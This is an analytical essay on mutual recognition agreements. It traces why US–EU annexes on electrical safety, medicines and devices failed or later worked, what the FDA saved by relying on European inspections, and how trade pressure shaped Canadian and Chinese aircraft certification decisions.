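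Nicolaidis and Shaffer conclude that no American constituency pressed OSHA to carry out the annex, though one might have if American exporters had needed something similar from Europe. American manufacturers already knew OSHA's procedures and had little trouble with them. Their trade association, which represented about 450 companies, at first opposed the annex. Recognising European laboratories would have helped the manufacturers' foreign competitors and exposed the laboratories that OSHA already recognised to new competition.

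The dispute was about who would check the European laboratories. Under the annex, EU authorities would choose the laboratories, and OSHA would rely on those authorities to visit them. The EU passed on applications from all 15 member states without much review, and most were not in English. OSHA rejected some because of the language or because they were incomplete. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 it began charging for its reviews. The Commission objected that this broke the agreement.

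The joint committee for electrical safety could have solved many of these problems, but its members cooperated little. In 2002 the press reported that the EU might suspend the electrical safety annex or withdraw from it. Neither side did so, and the annex stayed in the agreement but was never used.

The lack of an American constituency meant that OSHA could refuse with little political risk, but OSHA also had a reason to want to refuse. European authorities had little experience of checking laboratories in the way OSHA required, because their own system relied on manufacturers' declarations, so OSHA had some reason to doubt the checks it had agreed to rely on.

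The Commission later tried to get the same access without a reciprocal agreement. It asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for certain electrical products, and OSHA invited public comment in October 2008. EC&M's *Fair Trade* (2009) described this as the second time since 2005 that the agency had considered such a proposal for low-risk products. According to ISHN's *OSHA turns down EU's request for same system (12/20)* (2010), OSHA decided in December 2010 to keep its existing system. American exporters again had nothing to gain, since the EU already accepted their declarations.

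### Testing the explanations against the annexes

Nicolaidis and Shaffer divide the causes of mutual recognition into demand and supply. Demand is the value that firms and governments place on recognition, given how burdensome the alternatives are. Supply is whether those who would have to operate under it, above all regulators, are willing and able to make it work. They argue that supply usually determines whether an agreement comes about and what form it takes. On the supply side, they examine how compatible the two regulatory systems are, how independent regulators are of trade officials, and whether the countries share institutions for monitoring each other and settling disputes.

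Demand alone is a poor predictor of which annexes worked. About four-fifths of the trade was in sectors whose annexes failed, while the boat annex came into operation although its intended users barely wanted it. A narrower claim would be that an annex works only if firms in the importing state also want their regulator to change. This fits telecoms, where American manufacturers wanted the FCC to relax its control, and electrical safety, where they were content with OSHA. It fits medicines and medical devices less well. American business lobbied for change at the FDA and Congress passed a law in response, but both annexes still failed.

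Regulatory compatibility explains more. Telecoms firms had international standards, whereas European and American officials disagreed about how to regulate medical devices and even about what "good manufacturing practice" (GMP) meant. But compatibility does not easily explain why the annexes on boats and electrical equipment had different outcomes. In both cases, one side required outside certification and the other relied on manufacturers, with the EU requiring certification for boats and the United States for electrical equipment. If that difference were enough to block an annex, both should have failed.

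The boat annex required the EU to trust American certifiers, and the EU was used to relying on foreign certifiers because its members relied on each other's every day. The electrical annex required OSHA to trust European certifiers, but OSHA was not used to relying on certifiers in other countries.

Canada's experience also counts against an explanation based on compatibility alone. Canada evaluated the same 15 European drug inspection systems within its transition period, which was shorter than the American one. The variety of European inspectorates made the FDA's task slow and expensive, but evidently not impossible.

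The Commission's preferred explanation, the independence of American agencies, is incomplete, because an agency that is free to refuse also needs a reason to do so. In a 2004 review of its MRAs, the Commission concluded that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. But the FCC put both of its annexes into operation, and it is at least as independent as OSHA, which is part of the Department of Labor.

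The likely damage from a mistake may explain why the agreement worked for some products and not others. If a laboratory wrongly approves a telephone, the usual result is a bad connection or interference. A contaminated medicine or a faulty medical device can kill, and the public would hold the FDA responsible even if a European had signed the report. This fits the OECD's model of when a state should accept foreign tests.

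American agencies were not the only regulators to be cautious about some of these products. Canada wanted control over European certifiers of medical devices, and the EU's annex with Japan on electrical products came into force, but apparently neither side designated a certifier. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand worked well in five sectors, though little trade took place under them.

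Consumer groups also distrusted the agreement. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of American and European groups, set out its objections in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA's)* (2001). It rejected the drug annex because Americans would depend on foreign rules that their own regulators had judged only close enough to US rules. It rejected the device annex because private companies abroad would take over work done by the FDA. It objected least to arrangements in which foreign certifiers applied the importing country's rules and that country's regulator kept full responsibility for safety.

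These objections fit the failure of the two FDA annexes, but the electrical annex, which also applied the importing country's rules, failed too. The FDA also resisted the drug annex in 1996, well before the TACD paper. Consumer groups may have strengthened the FDA's resolve, but there is little sign that they caused its refusal.

The annexes also suggest that regulators do not always gain from MRAs. TACD cites an estimate that one part of the agreement would cost the American side more than $10 million to implement. An agency already short of staff could lose from an agreement for years before it saved anything, and if it never finished evaluating its partners, it would get nothing back. The FDA's hope of saving on foreign inspections may have made signing easier, but it was not enough for the agency to complete the evaluation.

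The best explanation combines several of these. Exporters' demand helped get the agreement signed and put their products on the list. An annex then came into operation if the regulator had little to give up, as with boats, or could make a change that domestic firms also wanted, as with telecoms. Six annexes are too few to separate the effect of incompatible rules from that of dangerous products, because medicines and medical devices had both. But the EU's plan for a balanced package clearly failed, since American exporters got the telecoms annex and the Europeans did not get the drug annex they had demanded in return. Linking the sectors had secured signatures, but it gave the FDA no reason of its own to carry out the drug annex.

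Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that mutual recognition agreements are easiest to operate in lightly regulated markets, but that a supplier's declaration can often serve the same purpose there more cheaply.

### Marine equipment and later attempts

A separate 2004 agreement between the United States and the EU, covering 49 types of marine equipment, went further than most of the 1998 annexes. The United States accepts a product for sale without another test if it meets EU requirements and a European notified body has certified it. The EU does the same for products that the US Coast Guard has certified under American requirements. Each side therefore accepts the other's approval, not just a laboratory's report on whether the product meets the importer's rules.

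This was possible because both sides had already aligned their rules with those of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. They did not have to negotiate common standards or accept a level of safety they had not already agreed to. TACD reported in 2001 that an early attempt to treat differing marine rules as equivalent had turned into a discussion of how to harmonise them, and took this as evidence that equivalence does not work for safety standards. The final agreement partly supports that view, because it relies on shared rules, but it also shows that an American regulator will accept foreign approvals of safety equipment under the right conditions.

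The Commission drew the same lesson in its 2004 review. It decided to pursue no more US MRAs of the traditional kind, in which the two sides keep different rules, and to prefer agreements made after the rules have been aligned. Even then, it wanted to proceed only if the agencies that would have to do the work were interested.

Twenty years later European officials were again asking for more mutual recognition. In January 2024 Lucian Cernat, the Commission official who had called MRAs a neglected tool, described greater emphasis on it as an "important priority" for the next meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, according to *EU official* (Monicken, 2024). *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a proposal from the European think tank ECIPE, suggested extending the 1998 agreement to machinery and electrical equipment. For electrical equipment used at work, that would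 mean asking OSHA once more to rely on European assessments.

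## What drug regulators gain from relying on each other's inspections

The revised drug annex came into operation on 1 November 2017, almost 19 years after the FDA began its first review of Europe's inspectorates. Exporters had already wanted fewer inspections in the 1990s but had not got them. The biggest change since then was that the FDA now had many more foreign factories to monitor than it could visit.

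### Why the second attempt succeeded

The first attempt cost the FDA millions of dollars and saved it nothing. According to *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FDA estimated that it had spent about $3 million on negotiations and preparation by March 1999. It expected to spend another $10 million, including about 125 years of staff time, by the end of the annex's first year in operation. It had about 30 criteria for judging a foreign inspection system but had not decided how to apply them. FDA officials already hoped, as they did in 2017, to move inspectors from Europe to other countries.

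But the need had grown. By 2015 the FDA was making more drug inspections abroad than at home, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). In 2023, 58% of the factories registered to make drugs for the American market were overseas, and nearly 40% of those were in India and China. In fiscal year 2019, the FDA had about 4,200 factories on its list and made about 1,700 inspections.

European factories were the obvious ones for the FDA to visit less often. *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (Wechsler, 2017) reported that the FDA inspected about 400 drug operations in the EU in 2016. Only 5% of these inspections found problems serious enough to call for regulatory action, and such findings were more common in China. Across all the FDA's drug inspections in 2019, the share was 13%. If the FDA moved 100 visits from Europe to factories with that average rate, it could expect about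 13 serious findings instead of 5. European inspectors could still find the problems that the FDA would have found in Europe.

American and European inspectors had also grown used to working together. In 2008 regulators discovered contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from China. According to the National Academies, the US government then arranged for the FDA to coordinate some inspections in China and India with European and Australian regulators. A two-year pilot at factories making active ingredients helped the agencies understand each other's methods.

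In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to recognise inspections by foreign regulators that could meet US requirements. The same law let the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections without asking the company, provided the foreign government could protect them. Before then, the FDA usually blacked out so much of its reports that other regulators could not rely on them.

The FDA also had an easier way to assess European inspectorates. The EU already ran audits in which inspectors from two member states assessed the inspectorate of a third, and in 2014 it invited the FDA to observe them. The revised annex also replaced the old test of equivalence with a test of whether an inspectorate is "capable". FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), a set of questions and answers, defines a capable inspectorate as one with the legal powers, resources, trained staff and safeguards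 against conflicts of interest to do the job. It need not follow the FDA's procedures.

These changes came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But exporters' demand alone cannot explain the different outcomes, because it was already strong in the 1990s.

### How a French inspection replaces an American one

Suppose a factory near Lyon makes tablets for French and American patients. Before the FDA could rely on French inspections there, its staff had to watch EU auditors assess the French inspectorate. The auditors used 78 indicators drawn from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which more than 50 regulators try to align their methods. They also watched French inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then made its own assessment, looking at French law, inspectors' training records, sample inspection reports and conflict-of-interest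 rules.

The FDA recognised France on the day the annex took effect, but did not recognise Germany until June 2019 or Slovakia until that July. Recognition can also be partial. Slovakia's covers only certain factories making active ingredients for oral medicines, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, which lists the recognised authorities.

Each inspectorate must also sign a commitment to keep American trade secrets confidential. After that, the FDA can ask for the French report on the Lyon factory, read it and decide whether to defer its own visit. Most other drug agreements rely mainly on certificates stating that a factory complies with the rules. A full report is more useful to a cautious regulator, which can see what the inspectors examined and reach its own conclusion.

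The FDA may still send its own inspectors to Lyon. Its officials told GAO they might do so if the French inspection had a different scope, if an informant had raised a concern, or if the case was likely to end in court. The United States also regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, while Europe treats them as cosmetics, so there may be no suitable European report. The FDA can ask French regulators to inspect on its behalf, but they may not have time.

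Recognition applies to routine inspections of factories whose medicines are already on sale. Before approving a new medicine, the FDA may want an inspection specific to that product. It can use a European report to help decide whether that inspection is necessary.

### What the FDA has saved

The first results were modest. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex to the U.S./EU Mutual Recognition* (Abdoo, 2019), an article by an FDA official, reported that the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU since November 2017. European inspectors had made 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had made 14 at theirs. According to the FDA's 2019 report on drug quality, quoted in the trade news item *MRA*, routine EU inspections fell by 25% that year.

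The numbers have since risen. The table combines figures from GAO, RAPS (a professional society for regulatory specialists), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections the FDA used or recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 100 | GAO |
| 2020 | More than 160 | GAO |
| 2022 | 44 | RAPS |
| 2023 | 190 | RAPS |
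| 2024 | 206 | FDA |
| 2025 | 393 | FDA |

The counts are not fully comparable. RAPS, for example, gives a different figure for 2024 (198), perhaps because the FDA's annual report also includes animal medicines. The 2022 figure is low because regulators everywhere made fewer inspections that others could use during the pandemic.

In 2025 the FDA spent about $77.2 million, excluding industry fees, on 992 foreign inspections of drug and medical device factories, or roughly $78,000 each. At that rate, the 157 inspections deferred by late 2019 would be worth about $12 million, and the 393 recognised in 2025 about $31 million.

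The FDA's cost estimates for the first attempt totaled about $13 million, or roughly twice that in today's prices. If the second attempt cost about the same, the savings from deferred inspections had not covered it by the end of 2019, but the savings from a single year like 2025 would.

This calculation probably overstates the saving. The FDA would not have visited every one of those factories in 2025, and a trip to Germany should cost less than one to China. Its staff also need time to read the European reports. There are continuing costs too, because the agreement requires new audits of each European inspectorate every five or six years. The National Academies note that governments often fail to anticipate such costs when they sign. Even if the true saving were only a third of the estimate, the agreement would pay for itself within a few years at the 2025 level.

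### Where the inspectors went instead

The FDA wanted the agreement partly so that it could inspect riskier factories elsewhere. Its inspections in Germany fell from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023, a much steeper fall than in its foreign inspections overall, which fell from 977 to 621. But the combined share of foreign inspections in India and China barely changed, from 48% to 49%, and the number there fell by about a third. Up to 2023, therefore, relying on European reports seems mainly to have helped the FDA cope with a shortage of inspectors and the after-effects of the pandemic.

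More recent figures fit the FDA's aim better. In 2024 the agency inspected 34% of the Indian factories on its list and 28% of the Chinese ones, compared with 24% of those in the United States, according to RAPS. The FDA's annual reports, which also include medical devices, show that inspections in India and China rose from 411 in 2024 to 435 in 2025, while total foreign inspections fell from 1,031 to 992.

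The FDA has relied much less on European inspections outside Europe, although these could spare it some of its hardest trips. It used about 30 in 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, when European inspectors were travelling less. Its annual report lists 12 in India and China for 2024 and none for 2025.

Relying on European reports has also made the remaining work less attractive. FDA officials told GAO that a larger share of foreign trips now went to India and China, which made travel longer and harder. One inspector took 41 hours to reach an assignment in China. Officials considered travel the main reason inspectors left. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug inspectors and lost 105. New inspectors usually need two or three years' experience before they can work abroad alone, so skipping an inspection in Germany does not immediately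 allow the FDA to do another in India.

### What nobody has measured

The FDA asked the National Academies to study recognition agreements around the world, some of them two decades old. The National Academies committee found a "dearth of data" on their results. Regulators with experience of the agreements called them useful but could not quantify the benefits. Most agreements did not call for any evaluation of their effects on health. The few reviews they provided for dealt mainly with whether the agreement was working as planned.

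The committee suggested counting the factories regulators inspected for the first time, their inspections in riskier places and the staff they moved there. It also suggested measuring how quickly regulators responded to alerts about bad manufacturing. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than its early operational figures.

The newer figures fill part of this gap. The FDA now relies on several hundred foreign inspections a year, which supports the claim that regulators save work. The evidence is not yet good enough to show that this saving improves public health. It would be difficult to establish whether patients receive fewer defective medicines as a result, because serious manufacturing failures are uncommon and have many causes.

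### Reliance without a bargain

A regulator that only wants to save work can rely on foreign decisions without promising anything in return, as Mexico did. Australia and Switzerland also have one-sided arrangements for approving medicines. Australia's regulator offers companies a faster review if they supply a full assessment from one of six authorities, including the FDA. Switzerland also accepts reports with confidential parts removed, but then works more slowly and often charges more. In both cases the company wants the approval and can provide the report itself, so its regulator and the foreign one may not need an agreement to exchange it.

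*Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation Among Asia–Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* reports that 18 of the 21 Asia-Pacific economies surveyed accepted foreign certificates of good manufacturing practice to reduce their own inspections. Only 13 belonged to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), so at least five accepted certificates without being members, although some of these had a recognition agreement with their neighbours.

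Under a formal recognition agreement, the FDA judges a foreign inspectorate in advance and can then use its reports routinely. From 2021 to 2023, the FDA used European inspection reports more than 100 times when reviewing drug applications, but used reports from other foreign regulators fewer than 20 times. Officials told GAO that without an agreement they had to assess each report separately, which took a lot of work. One report was only three pages long and had too little detail to use.

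None of this strictly requires the FDA to offer recognition in return. But the foreign inspectorate has to open its files, let Americans watch its audits and keep sending reports, and it has more reason to do so if its own inspectors can skip visits to the United States. A regulator that wants such close cooperation may therefore have to reciprocate, while one that can manage with certificates or reports from companies does not.

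Benefits to exporters may also be part of that exchange. Like most drug agreements, the annex spares importers from repeating the maker's batch tests, here for American medicines entering the EU. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), this began on 11 July 2019. On the same day, the FDA recognised Slovakia, the last EU member on its list for human medicines. On 29 May 2026, the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities, and the EU dropped repeat testing for animal medicines too.

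The timing suggests that the EU held back a benefit for American exporters until the FDA had assessed every EU member state. That is good evidence for the market-access explanation. It also shows how reciprocity can help a regulator's partner, because American companies had a reason to want the FDA to finish its assessments, even in countries where it had few factories to inspect.

### Health and trade as motives

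The revised annex states that it should "facilitate trade and benefit public health", but the National Academies observe that it came out of trade negotiations. Three of the Academies' committee members did not fully agree with a recommendation on future agreements because they thought it left trade negotiators in charge. They wanted medicines regulators to negotiate and conclude the agreements.

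When the two sides agreed the revised annex in March 2017, the FDA emphasised lower inspection costs and the chance to use more resources in riskier countries. One would expect a health agency to describe its motives this way, so its later conduct is better evidence of them.

In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, complained of a "double standard", because American factories usually received no warning while foreign ones often had weeks to prepare. The agency said it still found serious problems abroad more than twice as often as at home. *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025) linked the decision to a presidential order. The policy could protect patients, but it also answered American manufacturers' complaints about unequal treatment.

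The FDA recognised nearly twice as many foreign inspections in fiscal year 2025 as in 2024, although fiscal 2025 was already more than half over when the policy changed. If recognition were mainly a favour to foreign exporters, the FDA might have cut back on it at this point. The agency also lists its partners' reports, alongside its plans for more surprise visits, among the tools that help it use inspectors more effectively. It had recently lost staff, and pharmaphorum's *FDA ramps up unannounced inspections of foreign facilities* noted that it did not explain how this would affect its capacity. With fewer staff and more surprise visits planned, the FDA has good reason to keep using European reports.

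The EU has moved in the same direction. Since 1 October 2025, its regulators have been able to use FDA inspections made outside the United States (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). They decide case by case, and may postpone an inspection they would otherwise make before approving a medicine or a change to one. An Indian factory may gain more from this than an American one. American and European companies also buy from Indian factories, but the regulators' own saving is the simpler explanation for the change.

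Public health and saved work therefore explain more of the revival than of the original 1998 signing. Exporters helped get medicines into the agreement, and American companies stood to gain from its completion because it would end repeat batch tests. But the annex began to work only after the FDA urgently needed European inspections and had a practical way to check their quality.

A regulator will not rely on foreign inspectors just because doing so would save it a lot of work. The FDA could avoid its longest and most difficult trips if it could rely on inspectors in China and India, yet its recognition agreements are with the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It trusts the inspectors there, and it uses the time this saves to carry out more of its own inspections in China and India.

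## How aircraft approvals are exchanged between allies and between rivals

Aviation authorities rely on each other for more of the review than drug regulators do, because the importing state's validation starts from the exporting state's approval of the whole design. But few companies make large jets, so a slow validation can protect a domestic manufacturer from one of its main competitors. If the exporting state suspects that protection is the purpose, it can retaliate against the protected manufacturer.

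### From a home certificate to a foreign one

The Gulfstream G700 is a large business jet from the US state of Georgia. *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026) explains that the country where a company designs an aircraft is responsible for vouching for the design. Gulfstream therefore first needed a type certificate from the FAA, which issued it in March 2024. To sell the jet to Canadian owners, Gulfstream also had to apply to Transport Canada, which regulates aviation in Canada.

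The importing authority then decides how much of the design it needs to review. It may accept a small change to an existing aircraft without any review. Under an agreement signed in September 2025, the FAA recognises Singapore's approvals of minor modifications and of all repairs, and shortens its validation of certain other modifications (FAA's *The Federal Aviation Administration and the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore Enhance* (2025)). A new model needs a much fuller review. According to ch-aviation, Transport Canada treated the G700 as a new member of an existing family and eventually added it to the certificate of the older G650.

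During validation, the importing authority's engineers concentrate on new technology, differences between their rules and the exporting authority's, and any rule the exporting authority has waived. They can ask for more data or refuse approval. Each disagreement becomes an open issue, which the manufacturer may be able to close by running another test, changing the design or limiting how pilots use the aircraft.

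The main open issue with the G700 was fuel icing. Jet fuel contains a little water, which can freeze in very cold air and block the flow of fuel to the engines. FlightGlobal's *FAA exempts G700 and G800 from fuel-icing certification rules* reported that the FAA had temporarily exempted the G700 and its sister model, the G800, from some of its fuel-icing rules. Gulfstream has until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel system works properly in these conditions. Transport Canada had to decide whether to accept the same delay or wait for the proof.

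Canada approved the G700 on 23 February 2026. Each jet on the Canadian register also needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that it is fit to fly.

### What the treaties require

Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of modern international aviation, applies to rivals as well as allies. It requires each member state to accept the airworthiness certificate of an aircraft registered in another member state if the rules behind the certificate are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention.

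This duty helps airlines more than manufacturers. An American company can normally fly its own jet to Toronto under an American certificate. But Article 33 does not oblige Canada to let a Canadian company register the same type of jet, so the manufacturer still needs Transport Canada's approval to sell it there. The duty also has limits in an emergency. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, many governments closed their airspace to all aircraft of that type, including those registered abroad.

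Countries make aircraft sales easier through bilateral agreements. The United States has had one with Canada since 2000 and signed one with the EU in 2008. The preamble to the US–EU agreement lists among its aims "a high level of civil aviation safety worldwide" and lower costs for industry from "redundant regulatory oversight". *Experiences in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Pérez and Dudley, 2016) summarises an account of the agreement by Neil Eisner, a former lawyer at the US Department of Transportation. According to Eisner, it provides for "reciprocal acceptance of approvals and findings of compliance" with agreed standards, and for help with investigations into suspected violations.

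The aim of reducing redundant oversight fits the market-access explanation well. Boeing sells to European airlines and Airbus to American ones, so each side has a large exporter that would suffer if the other's regulator repeated every test. The 1998 medical device annex had no such balance. But similar rules and decades of experience with each other's work may have mattered as much to the American and European aviation authorities as trade did.

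### How long validation can take

Canada was unusually slow to approve four Gulfstream models. The dates below come from Lynch (2026), in *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800*.

| Model | FAA approval | Application in Canada | Canadian approval | Gap between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 | At least 7 years |
| G600 | 2019 | About 2020 | 15 February 2026 | At least 6 years |
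| G700 | March 2024 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 | 23 months |
| G800 | April 2025 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 | 10 months |

The G700 had approval from 11 other authorities, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), within a year of its American certificate. EASA approved the G800 at the same time as the FAA. Validation between allies therefore need not delay sales if the two authorities work in parallel.

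Gulfstream itself caused some of the delay to the G500 and G600 by not applying in Canada until a year or two after the FAA had certified the first of them. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Canadian Press that part of the rest came from a staff shortage at Transport Canada, which had lost people to retirement and transfers, according to paNOW's *Fact File* (2026). After the 737 MAX crashes, Canadian officials also wanted to examine American designs much more closely, because they had more or less rubber-stamped the FAA's approval of that aircraft.

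For a company that sells jets for tens of millions of dollars each, losing one sale to such a delay probably costs far more than the validation fees.

### The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump made the delay part of a wider trade dispute with Canada. He announced on social media that the United States was decertifying the Global Express jets made by Bombardier, Gulfstream's main Canadian competitor, and all other Canadian-made aircraft until Canada certified the Gulfstream jets. He said he would also charge a 50% tariff on every Canadian aircraft sold in the United States if Canada did not act immediately (Newsday, 2026). The White House later said he meant only new aircraft. More than 5,400 Canadian-built planes and helicopters were already on the American register.

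The United States is Bombardier's biggest market for private jets, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). But it was unclear whether the president could carry out the threat. Authorities had previously grounded aircraft only for safety reasons, and Gradek called decertification over trade unprecedented. Cameron Doerksen, an analyst at National Bank, doubted that the FAA could legally ground a plane because the president wanted it to (CKPG Today's *Transport minister will ‘not interfere’ with plane certification despite Trump threat* (2026)).

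The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, supported the complaint without saying whether he would carry out the threat. On 2 February he said he wanted a "level playing field", in which foreign authorities devoted as many resources to American products as the FAA did to theirs. Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) reported that the agency also expected other authorities to accept its certifications. AvBrief, in *FAA Chief Adds To Certification Discussion*, took him to mean that they should accept its exemptions too.

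Canada could have met the first demand by assigning more engineers to the Gulfstream applications, but the second would have left it little reason to validate American aircraft at all, even though the FAA itself still validates foreign aircraft.

Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, told reporters on 3 February that he did not interfere in certification but had "checked in" with the process. He had also spoken to the manufacturers. His department said it wanted to protect safety and regulatory integrity "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

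A week later Bedford said he thought the two sides had resolved the matter and that Canada would soon announce its approvals (CTV News). Transport Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February, 17 days after the threat. Morrison (2026) reports that when the news became public five days later, the minister's office said it was still discussing the other aircraft with the FAA. Transport Canada approved the G700 and G800 on 23 February.

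The next day MacKinnon again denied any political influence. He said that he became involved in certification only to make sure officials kept people's safety in mind, and that the Gulfstream applications had been at various stages (Lethbridge News Now's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026)). The approvals nevertheless let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026).

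### Did Canada change its mind about safety?

Canada had a plausible safety reason to wait. The FAA itself had asked for more evidence about fuel icing, and Canadian aircraft often operate in extreme cold. Gradek said Transport Canada had raised the same concern about all four models, and that the concern explained the delay better than any wish to protect Bombardier.

Trump's claim that Canada had refused to certify four Gulfstream jets for ten years is wrong. The FAA did not certify the oldest of them until 2018, and Gulfstream applied for Canadian approval about two years later. Bombardier benefited while Gulfstream could not sell these jets in Canada, but that does not show that officials delayed approval to help Bombardier.

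The sudden end of the delay is harder to explain on safety grounds. Canada approved the G700 and G800 while Gulfstream still had ten months to meet the FAA's condition on icing. Richard Leblanc, a professor of governance at York University, asked whether Canada was now certifying something it had earlier considered inadequate. He thought Transport Canada should explain what had changed, but he did not accuse it of giving way.

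Some technical work was under way before the threat. On 10 December 2025, Transport Canada approved a special condition for the G500 and G600 covering flight without normal electrical power, according to *Gulfstream certification* (2026) from Fliegerfaust, a blog about the Canadian aerospace industry. Transport Canada did not simply copy the American certificate, since its own certificate for the two models lists additional requirements, including some for the fuel system and for operation after long exposure to cold. Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, could not tell whether Gulfstream had already met them.

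Most likely, safety concerns and a staff shortage slowed the reviews, and the threat made Canada finish them. It could have done so partly by moving engineers to the Gulfstream applications, which would not have made the decision less safe. But for the G700 and G800, Canada also seems to have accepted a risk it had previously been unwilling to take. This was not reckless, since EASA and others had accepted the G700 under the same exemption, but it did change how much evidence Canada required. Trade pressure is the most obvious reason for the timing.

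Trade therefore helped Gulfstream get its approvals and probably also distorted the decision. Bombardier could lose far more in the United States than Gulfstream could gain in Canada, so the American government had leverage far out of proportion to the value of the Gulfstream sales.

### How the dispute ended

Canada had now done what Trump asked, but this did not secure Bombardier's access to the American market. Trade talks collapsed in August. The United States put tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada's retaliatory tariffs took effect in early September.

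On 7 September, Trump said Bombardier aircraft would no longer be sold in the United States. CBS News' *Bombardier caught in the crossfire of escalating U.S.-Canada trade feud* (2026) described the threat as a demand that the company build its aircraft in America. Trump also complained again that Canada had blocked Gulfstream, more than six months after Canada had approved all four jets. The unfinished certifications could no longer justify a ban, which suggests they had been only part of the reason for the first threat.

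Bombardier's American workers and suppliers gave it some protection. The company says it buys from 2,800 American suppliers, and its jets typically have at least 40% American content. Analysts warned that a ban would harm the American aerospace industry as well as Canada's (BNN Bloomberg's *A U.S. ban on Bombardier sales could ‘massively’ disrupt American aerospace* (2026)). Bombardier also employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, where Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, faced a difficult re-election campaign.

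In late September the United States banned imports of many Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and dairy products, but took no action against Bombardier. In October Trump dropped the threat after calls from Marshall and other Kansas lawmakers. He said he had always thought of Bombardier as a Canadian company and had now learned about its jobs in Kansas (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs*, 2026). In early November the company raised its free cash flow forecast for the year, citing strong demand for private jets (BNN Bloomberg, *Bombardier raises 2026 free cash flow forecast on strong private jet demand*, 2026).

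As of early December 2026, all four Gulfstream models have Canadian approval and Bombardier can still sell its jets in the United States. If Gulfstream misses the fuel-icing deadline at the end of the month, the FAA will have to decide whether to extend the exemption, and Canada would have to decide whether to accept any extension.

### What the United States and China wanted from each other

The United States and China do not trust each other as allies do, but each has had a strong commercial reason to recognise the other's aircraft. China is one of Boeing's most important markets, and airlines there cannot operate a new Boeing model until China approves it. China wanted American approval for the passenger jets it was beginning to develop. Many countries respect an FAA certificate, so having one would help a new manufacturer sell far beyond the United States.

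The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005. It allowed their authorities to accept each other's work but left the details to later procedures. The FAA then used China's first modern passenger jet, the ARJ21, to find out how well the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) could certify a large aircraft. American officials followed the Chinese review, a process the industry called shadow certification.

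The ARJ21, a regional jet with about 90 seats, first flew in 2008. The CAAC certified it at the end of 2014, but the FAA never did. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), has since renamed it the C909.

In 2017 the FAA and the CAAC agreed on new procedures for using each other's approvals of design, production and airworthiness. The Chinese authority presented them as full and equal recognition of both countries' aviation products. COMAC's larger jet, the C919, had made its first flight a few months earlier, so the timing seemed good for the company. The procedures gave COMAC a way to seek an American certificate but did not guarantee one, because the importing authority could still carry out its own validation.

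Boeing has benefited much more from recognition than COMAC has. Its jets make up a large part of Chinese airlines' fleets, while neither of COMAC's jets has an FAA certificate. The FAA has certified a Chinese aircraft, the Y-12, but it is a small propeller plane that does not compete with Boeing. These decisions could be a sign of protectionism, but the FAA might have made the same ones for safety reasons alone, because a small propeller plane is much easier to assess than an airliner.

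The American government can also hold back the C919 more directly, without questioning its safety, by restricting exports of the engines it depends on. These come from a joint venture between GE of the United States and Safran of France. In 2025, during a trade dispute, the government suspended some exports of engines and parts to COMAC, then allowed them again about a month later.

### China's slow return of the 737 MAX

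China was the first country to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, on 11 March 2019. The FAA followed two days later. Investigators found that in both crashes faulty sensor data caused automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. China was therefore right not to wait for the FAA, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft and knew its design best.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU did so two months later, after each had carried out its own review, so the crashes had weakened trust in the FAA among its allies too. The CAAC's conditions were that it approve the design changes, that pilots receive proper training, and that the crash investigations reach clear conclusions.

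China's aviation regulator accepted the modified Boeing 737 MAX in December 2021, about a year after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, and Boeing did not resume deliveries to them until January 2024.

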